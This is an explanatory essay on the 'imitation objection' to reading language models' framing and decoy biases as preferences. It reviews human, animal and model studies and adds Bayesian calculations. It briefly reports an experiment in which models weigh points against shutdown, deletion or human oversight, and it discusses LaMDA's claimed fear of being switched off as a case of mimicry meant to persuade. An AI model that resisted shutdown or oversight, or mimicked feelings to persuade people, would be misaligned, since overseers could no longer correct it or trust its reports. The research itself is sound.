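# The imitation objection to reading language-model decision biases as preferences

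## What are framing and decoy effects, and why might a model's version of them show a preference?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented cases in which people's choices depart in a predictable direction from decision theory's rules for rational choice. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently, for example as lives saved or as deaths. A decoy effect occurs when people become more likely to choose an option after someone adds a third option that is clearly worse than it. In recent years, researchers have put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have often found the same pattern. In this literature, a model "chooses" an option when its output names that option.

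Some readers take framing and decoy effects in language models as a sign that the models have preferences. A preference is a lasting tendency to rank outcomes that guides choice, though accounts differ on what else it requires. According to the imitation objection, a model trained on human writing would give human-like answers just by predicting what people would write, so the answers are no evidence that it has preferences of its own. The argument for preferences rests on the models' similarity to people, so this section describes the human effects first.

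### The Asian disease problem

The most famous framing effect comes from a question that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) put to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked the students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 read options described by how many people would be saved, and another group of 155 read the same story with the options described by how many would die.

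| Version | Program | What the students read | Expected survivors | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A | "200 people will be saved" | 200 | 72% |
| Lives saved | B | a 1/3 chance that "600 people will be saved", a 2/3 chance that "no people will be saved" | 200 | 28% |
| Deaths | C | "400 people will die" | 200 | 22% |
| Deaths | D | a 1/3 chance that "nobody will die", a 2/3 chance that "600 people will die" | 200 | 78% |

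Expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Program A saves 200 people for certain, and Program B saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 on average. Program C leaves 600 − 400 = 200 people alive. Under Program D, 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600 = 400 people die on average, which also leaves 200 alive. Besides having the same average, A and C are the same outcome described in two ways, and so are B and D.

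Since the expected values are equal, a cautious person can reasonably choose A and a bold one B. But no stable ranking puts A above B and also D above C, as the majorities did. Different students answered the two versions, so the study doesn't show any individual contradicting themselves. Still, if the two groups were alike, the fall from 72% to 22% for the sure option means that at least half of the students would have switched with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

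### Prospect theory and loss aversion

Their explanation is prospect theory, a model of how people do choose as opposed to how they should. A person first frames the options, which includes settling on a neutral reference outcome with a value of zero, and then evaluates each option as a gain or a loss from that point. An option that yields outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q has the overall value

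V = π(p) · v(x) + π(q) · v(y)

Here π turns a probability into a decision weight, and v, the value function, turns an outcome into a subjective value. The value function is S-shaped. It flattens as gains grow, so that the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and it flattens in the same way as losses grow. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. A common way to write such a curve is

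v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α for losses, with α between 0 and 1

Loss aversion is people's tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The number λ (lambda) measures it as the weight on losses divided by the weight on gains, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion.

A small calculation reproduces the students' reversal, with α set at 1/2 for illustration and the decision weights equal to the probabilities. When the wording is about lives saved, the reference point is 600 dead and every survivor is a gain, so A, worth √200 (about 14.1), beats B, worth 1/3 × √600 (about 8.2). When the wording is about deaths, the reference point is nobody dead and every death is a loss, so D, worth −λ × 2/3 × √600 (about −16.3λ), beats C, worth −λ × √400 (−20λ).

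In that last comparison λ multiplies both sides and drops out, so the reversal comes from the bend in the curve and the moved reference point, not from loss aversion. Loss aversion matters for bets that mix gains with losses. With a λ of 2 and the same curve, an even chance of winning or losing $100 is worth 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5, so a loss-averse person turns down a fair coin toss. People who write about models often conflate framing effects with loss aversion, but a model could show the framing effect with a λ of 1, so finding one effect doesn't establish the other.

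### The decoy effect

The decoy effect depends on which options are available. The stock example, from *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982), is a choice between six-packs of beer described by price and a quality rating out of 100. One costs $1.80 and rates 50, and another costs $2.60 and rates 70, so neither is better on both counts. A third beer is then added at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the third because it has a higher rating at the same price, but the second does not because it costs more. The first beer is called the target, the second the competitor and the third the decoy.

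Almost nobody should buy the decoy, and it drew about 2% of choices in the experiment, so its presence should not change how people choose between the other two items. Most theories of choice assume a weaker condition, called regularity, under which adding items to a menu can never raise the probability of choosing an item already on it. In symbols, if every item on menu S is also on menu T, then for any x on S, Pr(x; S) ≥ Pr(x; T).

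Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, and the results violated regularity. One car drew 44% of choices without a decoy and 66% with one. Across all six categories, the decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points when different students were compared. Among the 93 students who repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the gain was much smaller, with the target's share at 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller gain to students repeating their earlier answers.

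The cause of the decoy effect is less clear, and the paper offers several possible mechanisms. The decoy widens the range of quality ratings from 20 points to 30, which may make the competitor's 20-point lead look smaller. People may also be saving effort, because they can easily see that the target beats the decoy, while any comparison with the competitor means trading price against quality. A student might even assume the decoy is popular and lean towards the similar target out of a wish to choose as others would. These mechanisms involve quite different computations that produce the same effect, and the experiment did not determine which was responsible. Anyone who infers a human process from a model's decoy effect faces the same uncertainty with less evidence.

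### How a language model comes to answer such questions

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In pretraining, they split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust a neural network's numerical parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. The resulting network can continue almost any text, including a psychology questionnaire. In post-training, developers teach the network to follow instructions. They train it on examples of requests with good responses (instruction tuning) and push it towards the kinds of answer that human raters like best (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Users then interact with a character, the assistant, whose words the network produces.

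A model could pick up a bias in pretraining, post-training or both. The pretraining text records how people choose, and may well contain the Asian disease problem itself along with the usual answers to it. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reports that instruction tuning and human feedback introduced or amplified three biases: the decoy effect, the certainty effect (the extra weight people give to a sure outcome) and belief bias (judging an argument valid because its conclusion is believable). *CogBias* (2026) cites work in which instruction-tuned models reacted more strongly to gain and loss wording.

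### Framing effects in models

In an early demonstration, Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, on 704 versions of the disease problem. They varied the population from 60 to 6,000 and the fraction saved for certain from 1/6 to 5/6, always with a gamble of equal expected value. They also moved the risky option between positions and labels so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference. When the gamble's chance of success was below one half, as in the original problem, GPT-3 took the gamble in 11.3% of cases under the lives-saved wording and 60.0% under the deaths wording. When the chance was above one half, it took the gamble most of the time under both wordings, 84.4% and 93.8%. Averaged over all the gambles, the figures were 45.4% and 74.1%, compared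 with 28% and 78% for the students in the 1981 study. The low-probability cases make the fairer comparison, because the students saw only a one-in-three gamble. In those cases, the change of wording moved GPT-3 by about 49 points, compared with 50 for the students.

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, found that the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard each picked one program under the positive wording and the other under the negative, although Bard answered consistently on a retest in August 2023. The result is weaker evidence of a preference because the prompt opened by telling the model to "imagine you are a human without access to reference materials", which is close to a request for imitation.

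The closest recent counterpart to the 1981 study is *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). It uses four scenarios with 600 units at stake (people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm, hectares in a wildfire), each worded both as gains and as losses. Every model ran 30 times on each version, with the position of the safe option shuffled. The table shows these results alongside those from Tversky and Kahneman's students and from Jones and Steinhardt's low-probability GPT-3 cases.

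| Who answered | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% |
| GPT-3, gambles below one half | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% |

The gap between the two wordings ranges from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, and it is always in the same direction as in people. The models almost always choose the safe option under gain wording, but this may partly reflect how two of the scenarios are written. They give the gamble's chance of success only as a range from 10% to 50%, and at the 30% midpoint the gamble is slightly worse than the sure option. That could raise the safe share under both wordings, but it cannot explain the difference between them.

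All six models answered without a separate reasoning step, which may matter a good deal. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, also from 2026. In it, conversational models were sensitive to the frame, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not. If that holds up, only some ways of producing an answer lead to the human-like framing effect.

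In a much wider survey, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on a different game, 20 times per wording. Everyone in the world picks A or B. Those who pick A survive, and those who pick B die unless more than half of people pick B. One wording stressed that a person who picks A will survive; the other stressed that everyone survives if more than half pick B. The share picking B rose from 4.3% under the first wording to 68.8% under the second. The Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, while DeepSeek's rose only from 25% to 35%.

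This is very strong evidence that wording changes models' choices, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the disease problem is. Whether B is a good choice depends on what the others will do. If they are reading the same text, wording that dwells on collective survival is a reason to expect more of them to pick B, so a chooser with a fixed ranking of outcomes could sensibly switch. That explanation doesn't apply to the disease problem, where nobody else's choice matters.

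Framing effects are not large in every test. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3 act as college admissions officers, and asked them either whether to admit or whether to reject identical applicants. Without a personality prompt, admission rates under the two wordings differed by no more than about six percentage points for each model. The task involves no gamble, so it tests a related effect and does not contradict the results above. But it suggests that "susceptible to framing" is too coarse a description of a model.

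### Decoy effects in models

The evidence on decoys is thinner. One numerical result comes from *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), which simulates language-model agents choosing between a fast toll road and a slower free one. Adding an inferior third road, which few agents took, raised another road's share of traffic from 69% to 74% in one toll setting and from 55% to 66% in another. These gains of 5 and 11 points are about the size that Huber and colleagues found among students. But they come from a simulated road system that evolves over many rounds, and a single model answering a single question might behave differently.

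He and Liu also count the decoy effect among six biases that they call prevalent in their four models. Their test used scenarios such as a choice between three smartphones, where the decoy has the same camera and memory as the target but a weaker battery. The prices they list for the decoy include $600, against $800 or $900 for the other two phones. At $600, the decoy is a reasonable purchase because neither of the other phones dominates it, so a shift in choice is not a decoy effect in the 1982 sense.

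### Two arguments from a shared bias

The imitation objection is aimed at an argument that compares models with people. People's choices flip with the wording, yet nobody concludes that people have no goals. Models' choices flip in the same direction, so flipping alone does not rule out their having preferences. This argument defends against critics who cite the table above to claim that anything so easily swayed cannot prefer one outcome to another.

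There is good evidence for its premise about people. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 respondents two choices at once: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of respondents, and the risky gain and the sure loss by 3%. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other people saw the two combined bets, all of them chose the better one. People already preferred more money, but presenting the bets as two separate choices kept them from applying that preference.

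It is less certain whether anything similar underlies models' choices. In a further part of their experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand let the models open up to four cards of information about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap between wordings shrank from 62 points to 4, as if it had recognized that the wordings were equivalent, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the cards also counted against the gamble, so a model could move toward the safe option under both wordings without recognizing that the two descriptions match.

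The defensive claim, that inconsistency does not rule out preferences, survives this because it is a weak claim. It does not show that a model has preferences, since a coin is inconsistent too and has none. But the claim has some support, because the rule that people and models break describes an ideal. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes the modern theory of choice under risk as "a normative model of an idealized decision maker", not a description of real people. A chooser who breaks the rule therefore falls short of the ideal but is still a chooser.

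One could go further and treat the shared bias as positive evidence of a preference. A system that only computed expected values would find the two disease programs equal and have no reason to switch between them. A system that answered at random would split evenly under both wordings. But a system that valued outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, on a curve like the one above, would switch just as the students did. The reversal therefore favours valuation over arithmetic and chance. It does not favour valuation over the prediction of human answers, because a system that predicted those answers would switch too, and this is the basis of the imitation objection.

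*Alignment Revisited* (2025) comes close to the positive claim. It found that minor changes of context can substantially alter the preferences models express, and it suggests that if future models' revealed preferences (the rankings inferred from their choices) systematically departed from their stated ones, this could be read as evidence of "internal modeling and intentional state". This is speculation about future systems, and the experiments covered three models, one of which was left out of the main analysis because its answers were too neutral to show a stated preference. The suggestion also conflicts with the usual reading of the human data.

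Framing effects in people are more often evidence against stable preferences than for them. The abstract of *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) describes the dependence of preference on wording as "a significant concern for the theory of rational choice". The paper compares a change of frame to a change of viewpoint on two mountains, whose apparent heights may swap as the observer moves. The mountains' real heights stay the same, which suggests that people have underlying preferences that framing obscures. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others who write about constructed preference doubt this. They think people often have no existing ranking of the options and build one while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent. If so, the 50-point swing in the disease problem would mean that many of the students had no settled preference between the sure program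 and the gamble until they read the question.

Constructed preference is compatible with the defensive claim. The students presumably wanted fewer people to die under either wording, and that goal can be stable even if their ranking of two equally good programs is not. But constructed preference is a problem for the positive claim. If the flip is evidence against a standing ranking in people, it is also evidence against one in a model, so defenders of the positive claim cannot count it in their favour. They can still appeal to a common cause, the hypothesis of a shared decision structure, on which the model weighs options by computations like those that produce the bias in people. Even under that hypothesis, a large effect would not help their case. There is less reason to attribute a settled ranking of the sure option and the gamble to Llama 4 Maverick, with its 79-point gap, than to the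 students of 1981.

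## What does the imitation objection claim?

In full, the imitation objection has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The text that developers use for pretraining records a vast number of human choices, many of them biased, along with psychologists' reports of those biases.
2. Pretraining makes a network good at predicting such text, so the network can produce the answers people tend to give, even to new questions.
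3. A network that only predicted human answers would therefore show framing and decoy effects, whether or not it had a preference of its own.
4. A bias is evidence of a preference only if the bias is more likely when the preference exists than when it doesn't.
5. Framing and decoy effects are about as likely in a network that only predicts people as in one with a preference organised like a person's.

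Conclusion: taken by itself, a model's human-like bias is no evidence that the model has a preference of its own.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, sum up the idea behind premises 1 to 3 as "LLM see, LLM do" (LLM means large language model). In their experiments, ChatGPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, which suggests that the copying can be shallow.

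Premise 2 leaves out post-training, where human raters may favour biased answers. Defenders of the objection can treat bias learned this way as another kind of imitation, because it still comes from people's judgements.

Premise 5 is much easier to dispute. According to premise 3, imitation would produce the bias, but it is a further empirical claim that a real preference would be no more likely to produce it. The word "only" also matters, because a network might predict people's answers by weighing options much as people do. It would then share people's decision structure, which the objection is supposed to make unnecessary for explaining the bias.

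### Four versions of the objection

The objection has four versions, which differ in where they locate the source of the model's answer.

In the recall version of the objection, the model saw the Asian disease problem many times in pretraining and repeats the usual answer. If so, the bias should be strongest in the famous wording and fade as the story and the numbers move away from it. If an experimenter changed the numbers so that the gamble was clearly better, the model should still pick the sure program whenever the options were described in terms of lives saved. Simple recall does not easily explain Chandramouli and Gernand's results, because their models showed the framing effect for wildfires and municipal equipment as well as for an outbreak. But those scenarios keep the structure of the textbook problem, so a looser kind of recall might explain them.

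In the prediction version of the objection, the model estimates how a typical respondent would answer and gives that answer, whether or not it has seen the question before. The bias should then carry over to unfamiliar scenarios, be absent where people lack it, and change when the prompt describes a different population. The model should also give similar answers when asked what it would choose and what people would choose.

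This version is ambiguous, because a model can copy a population in two ways. A model that reproduced the spread of the 1981 answers would choose the sure program 72% of the time under the lives-saved wording and 22% under the deaths wording. A model that always gave the most common answer would always choose it under the first wording and never under the second. GPT-4o chose it 100% and 59% of the time, which matches neither pattern. This comparison is rough because GPT-4o's figures pool four scenarios, while the students answered only one. Still, it shows that the claim "the model predicts people" cannot be tested until someone specifies which people and which kind of prediction.

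In the character version of the objection, the bias belongs to the character whose words the network produces. Shanahan, in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, discusses the idea that agents built from language models are "mere" simulacra of human behaviour, and that what they do is "merely" role play. If so, changing the character should change the bias. The same network should answer cautiously as an insurance clerk and boldly as a poker player. Talboy and Fuller's prompt, which told the model to imagine being a human, may have unintentionally set up such a character. A network can keep a character consistent over many questions, so even a very stable bias doesn't count against the character version, though it would count against the recall version. Whether a stable character's bias counts as a preference is a separate, philosophical question.

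The no-stakes version holds that no answer from a model could express a preference, because nothing happens to the model as a result of its answer. This is a different kind of objection, since it makes no prediction about what the model will answer and would apply equally to a model that had never processed human writing. It may also rule out too much. The students of 1981 had nothing at stake either, because the disease was imaginary, yet few people conclude that they had no preferences about saving lives. The natural reply is that the students cared about lives outside the questionnaire, and their answers drew on that concern. The dispute then depends on whether a model's answers are connected to anything it does elsewhere.

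Researchers have tested language models with a method borrowed from work on animals. In an experiment described in Scientific American, a team gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying voltage and noted how strong a shock made them abandon their shells. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, built a comparable trade-off for language models. The model's goal was to maximise points, and it earned 1, 2 or 3 points by picking that number. Picking 3 also brought a penalty with a stated intensity from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, the penalty was reduced computing capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth condition, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers ran each intensity 50 times.

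In 23 of 48 pairings of a model with a kind of stake, the stake's intensity had a statistically significant link to the model's choices. Only five pairings, or 10.4%, met Mikaelson and colleagues' standard for a coherent preference (the paper's introduction gives 8.3%), and 26 showed no trade-off. This is some evidence that the models they tested lack settled preferences about such outcomes. It does little to settle the no-stakes version of the objection, because the penalties existed only in the prompt. A coherent result would not have ruled out imitation either, because human writing often depicts machines that dread being switched off.

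### The objection in terms of probability

Premises 4 and 5 are claims about probability, and a small calculation makes them precise. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are just two possibilities: the model has a preference organised like a person's, or it only imitates. Someone who gives the preference a probability of 0.20 before seeing any bias should revise it by Bayes' rule:

P(preference | bias) = 0.20 × P(bias | preference) / [0.20 × P(bias | preference) + 0.80 × P(bias | imitation)]

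P(bias | preference) is the chance of seeing the bias if the preference exists, and P(bias | imitation) is the chance of seeing it if the model only imitates. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| P(bias given preference) | P(bias given imitation) | Calculation | Probability of preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) | 0.27 |
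| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72) | 0.14 |

If a model is equally likely to show the bias whether it has a preference or only imitates human answers, seeing the bias doesn't change the probability that it has a preference, whatever that probability was to begin with. If the bias is more likely under a preference, seeing it raises that probability slightly. If the bias is more likely under imitation, seeing it lowers the probability. This could happen if a model that cared about the number of deaths would often notice that the two wordings describe the same outcomes, while a model copying human answers would not.

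The more likely imitation alone is to produce a bias, the less the bias can raise the probability that the model has a preference. If imitation produces the bias nine times in ten, then even if a preference would always produce it, observing the bias raises the probability of a preference from 0.20 to only about 0.22.

Adding more biases may not help either. Five independent biases, each with the likelihoods in the second row, would raise the probability from 0.20 to about 0.65. But the biases are probably not independent, because training on human text could produce all of them. If a model answers as people do about diseases, it is not very surprising that it also does so about smartphones.

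A value of 0.9 for imitation may be too high. The reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' comparison did not react to the frame, although their developers presumably trained them on much the same human writing as other models, so human text alone doesn't seem to make the bias close to certain. This doesn't help the argument for preferences, because if those reasoning models have preferences, their preferences didn't produce the bias either. The bias may be less likely under both explanations, with the ratio between the two likelihoods unchanged.

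### The gaming problem

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in asking whether AI systems can feel. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, in an essay carried by YFile (2023), describe the gaming problem, in which non-sentient systems use human-generated training data to mimic behaviours likely to persuade people that they are sentient. Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it had a deep fear of being turned off. Such a report from a person would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so Andrews and Birch think its report should not persuade anyone.

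Gaming doesn't require any intention to deceive. For example, researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that shows pained facial expressions when trainee doctors press on it. These expressions aren't evidence of pain, because the robot maps pressure to expressions modelled on human ones.

In *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch (2024) explains why collecting more markers doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who study animals look for many markers of sentience, because any single one could occur without it. They assume that the set is much more likely to occur in a sentient animal than in a non-sentient one. Birch argues that this assumption fails for a system with information about the criteria. The assumption is premise 4 applied to a group of markers, and it fails for the same reason that five biases may be little stronger evidence than one.

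The two problems are closely parallel, but they differ in a way that helps the imitation objection. Birch's account of gaming includes systems that aim to persuade people, as when a company fakes eco-friendliness for its customers. That would be an odd explanation for a framing effect, because few people would fake an inconsistency to look as if they had preferences. A system that aimed to persuade people would also already have something like a preference. The robotic patient is a better comparison because it reproduces a human response without having any goal.

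Andrews and Birch also claim more than the probabilities support. Their essay in YFile treats a marker that is susceptible to gaming as having no evidential value, but susceptibility only shows that mimicry could produce the marker. The marker has no evidential value when mimicry is as likely as the real thing to produce it, and a critic has to argue for that case by case. The same applies to premise 5.

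### Animals with no human answers to copy

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch uses a mouse to illustrate the contrast with animals. If a mouse behaves as if it were sentient, observers need not worry that it has studied what people find convincing. The same reasoning applies to decision biases, and two lines of research show to what extent.

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to trade metal discs for food. In the main experiments, five monkeys each had 12 discs per session and could give each disc to either of two human traders holding out pieces of apple. The traders sometimes added or removed a piece before handing the food over, so a monkey could receive more or less than it had been shown. The traders swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that preferred one of them had to follow that person from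 side to side. The table shows what the monkeys did once their choices had settled.

| Experiment | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trades with trader 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shows 1, gives 1 | shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
| 2 | shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
| 3 | shows 1, gives 1 | shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

A trader who sometimes gave one piece and sometimes two was equally likely to give either. In experiment 1 the monkeys chose the trader who gave more food on average. In experiment 2 both traders gave the same amount on average, and all five monkeys preferred the trader whose extra piece looked like a bonus to the one whose missing piece looked like a loss. They did so even though they had just learned in experiment 1 to choose the trader who showed two pieces.

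The evidence for loss aversion comes from comparing experiments 2 and 3. In experiment 2, trader 1 offers half a chance of a gain and trader 2 half a chance of a loss, and both facts favour trader 1. In experiment 3 only a certain loss favours trader 1. If the preference is stronger in experiment 3, then

loss > ½ × loss + ½ × gain, and therefore loss > gain

The difference between 71% and 79% is significant for the five monkeys pooled (p < .023), but not for any single monkey at the usual 5% level. Every monkey did experiment 3 after experiment 2, so practice may account for part of the gap. The preference for bonuses over losses is much better supported than loss aversion.

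*Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) reviews a later capuchin study by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that comes closer to the Asian disease problem. One trader always gave two pieces, and the other gave one or three with equal chances. When both traders began by showing three pieces, so that two looked like a loss, the monkeys preferred the gamble. When both began by showing one, the monkeys preferred the sure two pieces, though less strongly.

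Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) attribute the 2006 results to differences in how long the monkeys waited for their food, and report three experiments with monkeys and humans that are consistent with this explanation. It fits experiment 3 well, because only the trader who removed a piece had an extra step to perform. It fits experiment 2 less obviously, because both traders altered the dish on half of the trades. Paglieri and colleagues describe a rerun of the later study in which adult humans followed the monkeys' exact procedure and did not reverse their choices as the monkeys had. They caution that the adults may have found the repeated trading boring or embarrassing. Still, it is awkward to say the monkeys share a human bias that humans didn't show under the same conditions.

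Suppose the capuchins' pattern has a 90% chance of appearing if they value food relative to what the trader first showed, and a 10% chance otherwise. Seeing the pattern would then raise a starting probability of 0.20 for that kind of valuing to about 0.69. The delay explanation raises the 10%. If it raised it to 45%, the result would be about 0.33, still well above 0.20. Copying human answers is not among the rival explanations here, because these monkeys had never traded before, made their choices alone and could not have read about anyone else's. Even if the critics are right, a monkey that avoids a slow trader prefers to eat sooner. The criticism concerns which preference the monkeys have, whereas the imitation objection casts doubt on whether a model has any.

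The capuchins also gave evidence of preferences that doesn't depend on bias. In an earlier test, Chen and colleagues halved the price of apples and cut each monkey's budget to compensate. Two of the three monkeys then raised the share of their discs they spent on apples, from 47% to 69% and from 42% to 64%, while the third still spent about half.

Decoy effects occur in much simpler creatures. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons, yet it reliably picks the better of two foods that differ in one respect, such as caloric concentration, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species. In an experiment by Latty and Beekman, adding a food of lesser value changed the slime mould's preference between two better ones. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes this as a violation of the rule that an irrelevant extra option should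 not change how a chooser ranks the others. The same article discusses house-hunting ants that, as a colony, follow the rule in some situations. It treats positive feedback, in which an option that gains some support attracts more, as the key heuristic in such collective decisions.

The slime mould had no human answers to copy, so its behaviour is stronger evidence than a model's would be that the menu really affects choice. It is still weak evidence of a human-like way of deciding. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces comparable violations in a tiny worm to interactions within single sensory neurons. Ruling out imitation therefore leaves other explanations, including mechanisms far simpler than weighing one option against another.

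### What the objection leaves open

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that one kind of evidence is worthless. In the first row of the probability table, the chance of a preference stayed at 0.20. Someone arguing that models have no preferences needs a separate reason, and someone who thinks they do can look for evidence that imitation explains less well.

The objection also weakens, rather than supports, the idea that inconsistency rules out preferences. It would apply equally to a model that copied perfectly consistent people. And if a model switches between the disease programs only because it predicts people who switch, the switching is not evidence of how stable its own preferences are, if it has any. Critics can't treat the same answers both as mere copying and as proof that the model has no settled preferences. A chatbot's statement that it has no preferences doesn't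 settle the matter either, because training shaped that answer too.

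## How much of the bias is copied from text?

According to the imitation objection, models get their biases from human writing. That writing can be in the training text or in the prompt. Copying from the prompt is easier to demonstrate because experimenters can change the prompt.

### Copying an arbitrary preference from the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih ran four studies of this kind on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Each condition had 100 sessions per model, and nothing carried over between sessions.

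The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. The prompt added that people still preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The names were swapped in half of the sessions. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The lottery carries no real risk because it always pays the equivalent of 10.

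When the sure amount was also 10, following people's preference did not reduce the expected value, and 37.5% of sessions did so, taking the sure amount in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, following people's preference halved the expected value, and 17.0% of sessions still did so. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that copying weakens as the loss in expected value grows but does not disappear.

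The preferences in the prompt give no good reason to take the 5 sure Tenits. The smallest premium that fits them makes a Tenit worth 12/11 of a Tana. At that rate the lottery is worth about 9.6 Tenits (½ × 10 + ½ × 10 × 11/12). In the sessions that took the 5 sure Tenits, the model copied the direction of the human preference but ignored its size.

In the second study, people's choices implied no preference between the currencies. The prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 413 Tenits to 407 Tanas, as would anyone who valued the two equally. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as in the first study, with an effect size of 0.72. (The paper gives the first study's effect size as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another.) In every session, GPT-4o's written answers contained the mistaken inference that people preferred Tenits.

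That mistake is understandable, because the prompt introduced the figures with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A trusting reader would look for a difference and take the examples to illustrate it. People given the same prompt might have drawn the same conclusion, but Yechiam and Tarabeih tested only models.

### Copying loss aversion from the prompt

The other two studies tested loss aversion. The model accepted or rejected each of a series of coin tosses that paid $6 on a win, with losses ranging from $2 to $7 in the third study and from $2 to $10 in the fourth. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated λ as the average of two ratios: $6 divided by the smallest loss the model rejected, and $6 divided by the largest loss it accepted. A session that accepted a loss of $4 and rejected one of $5 would give λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35.

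Before answering, the models in the third study read about a fictitious experiment with either 10,583 or 43 participants. In one version the participants were loss-averse, and about 60% rejected the bet that risked $5 to win $6. In the other they were gain-seeking, and about 80% accepted it.

In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of a real meta-analysis, a paper that pools the results of many earlier ones. Brown and colleagues had found an average human λ of 1.96 across 150 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the same data and found only 1.07 for bets with gains and losses of equal size. Walasek and colleagues found 1.31, and the models' answers after reading that abstract fell between their answers after reading the other two.

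| What the model read first | λ of GPT-4o | λ of Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse sample of 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse sample of 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking sample of 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking sample of 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.09 when the model had no paper to read. It rose to 1.52 when the model read all of Brown and colleagues' paper instead of just the abstract, even though the paper presents loss aversion as a bias.

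Yechiam and Tarabeih take the models' indifference to sample size as a sign of shallow copying. If 60% of 43 people reject a bet, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the wider population could easily be evenly split. With 10,583 people, the standard error is about half a point. But 60% is the best guess from either sample. A small sample mainly gives readers more reason to rely on their own view, so the result also suggests that the models had no strong view of their own about these bets.

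### What copying from the prompt shows

These studies are good evidence that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 use reports of human behaviour as a guide when the prompt contains them. The imitation objection depends on a different claim, that the biases models show without such reports come from human choices in their training text.

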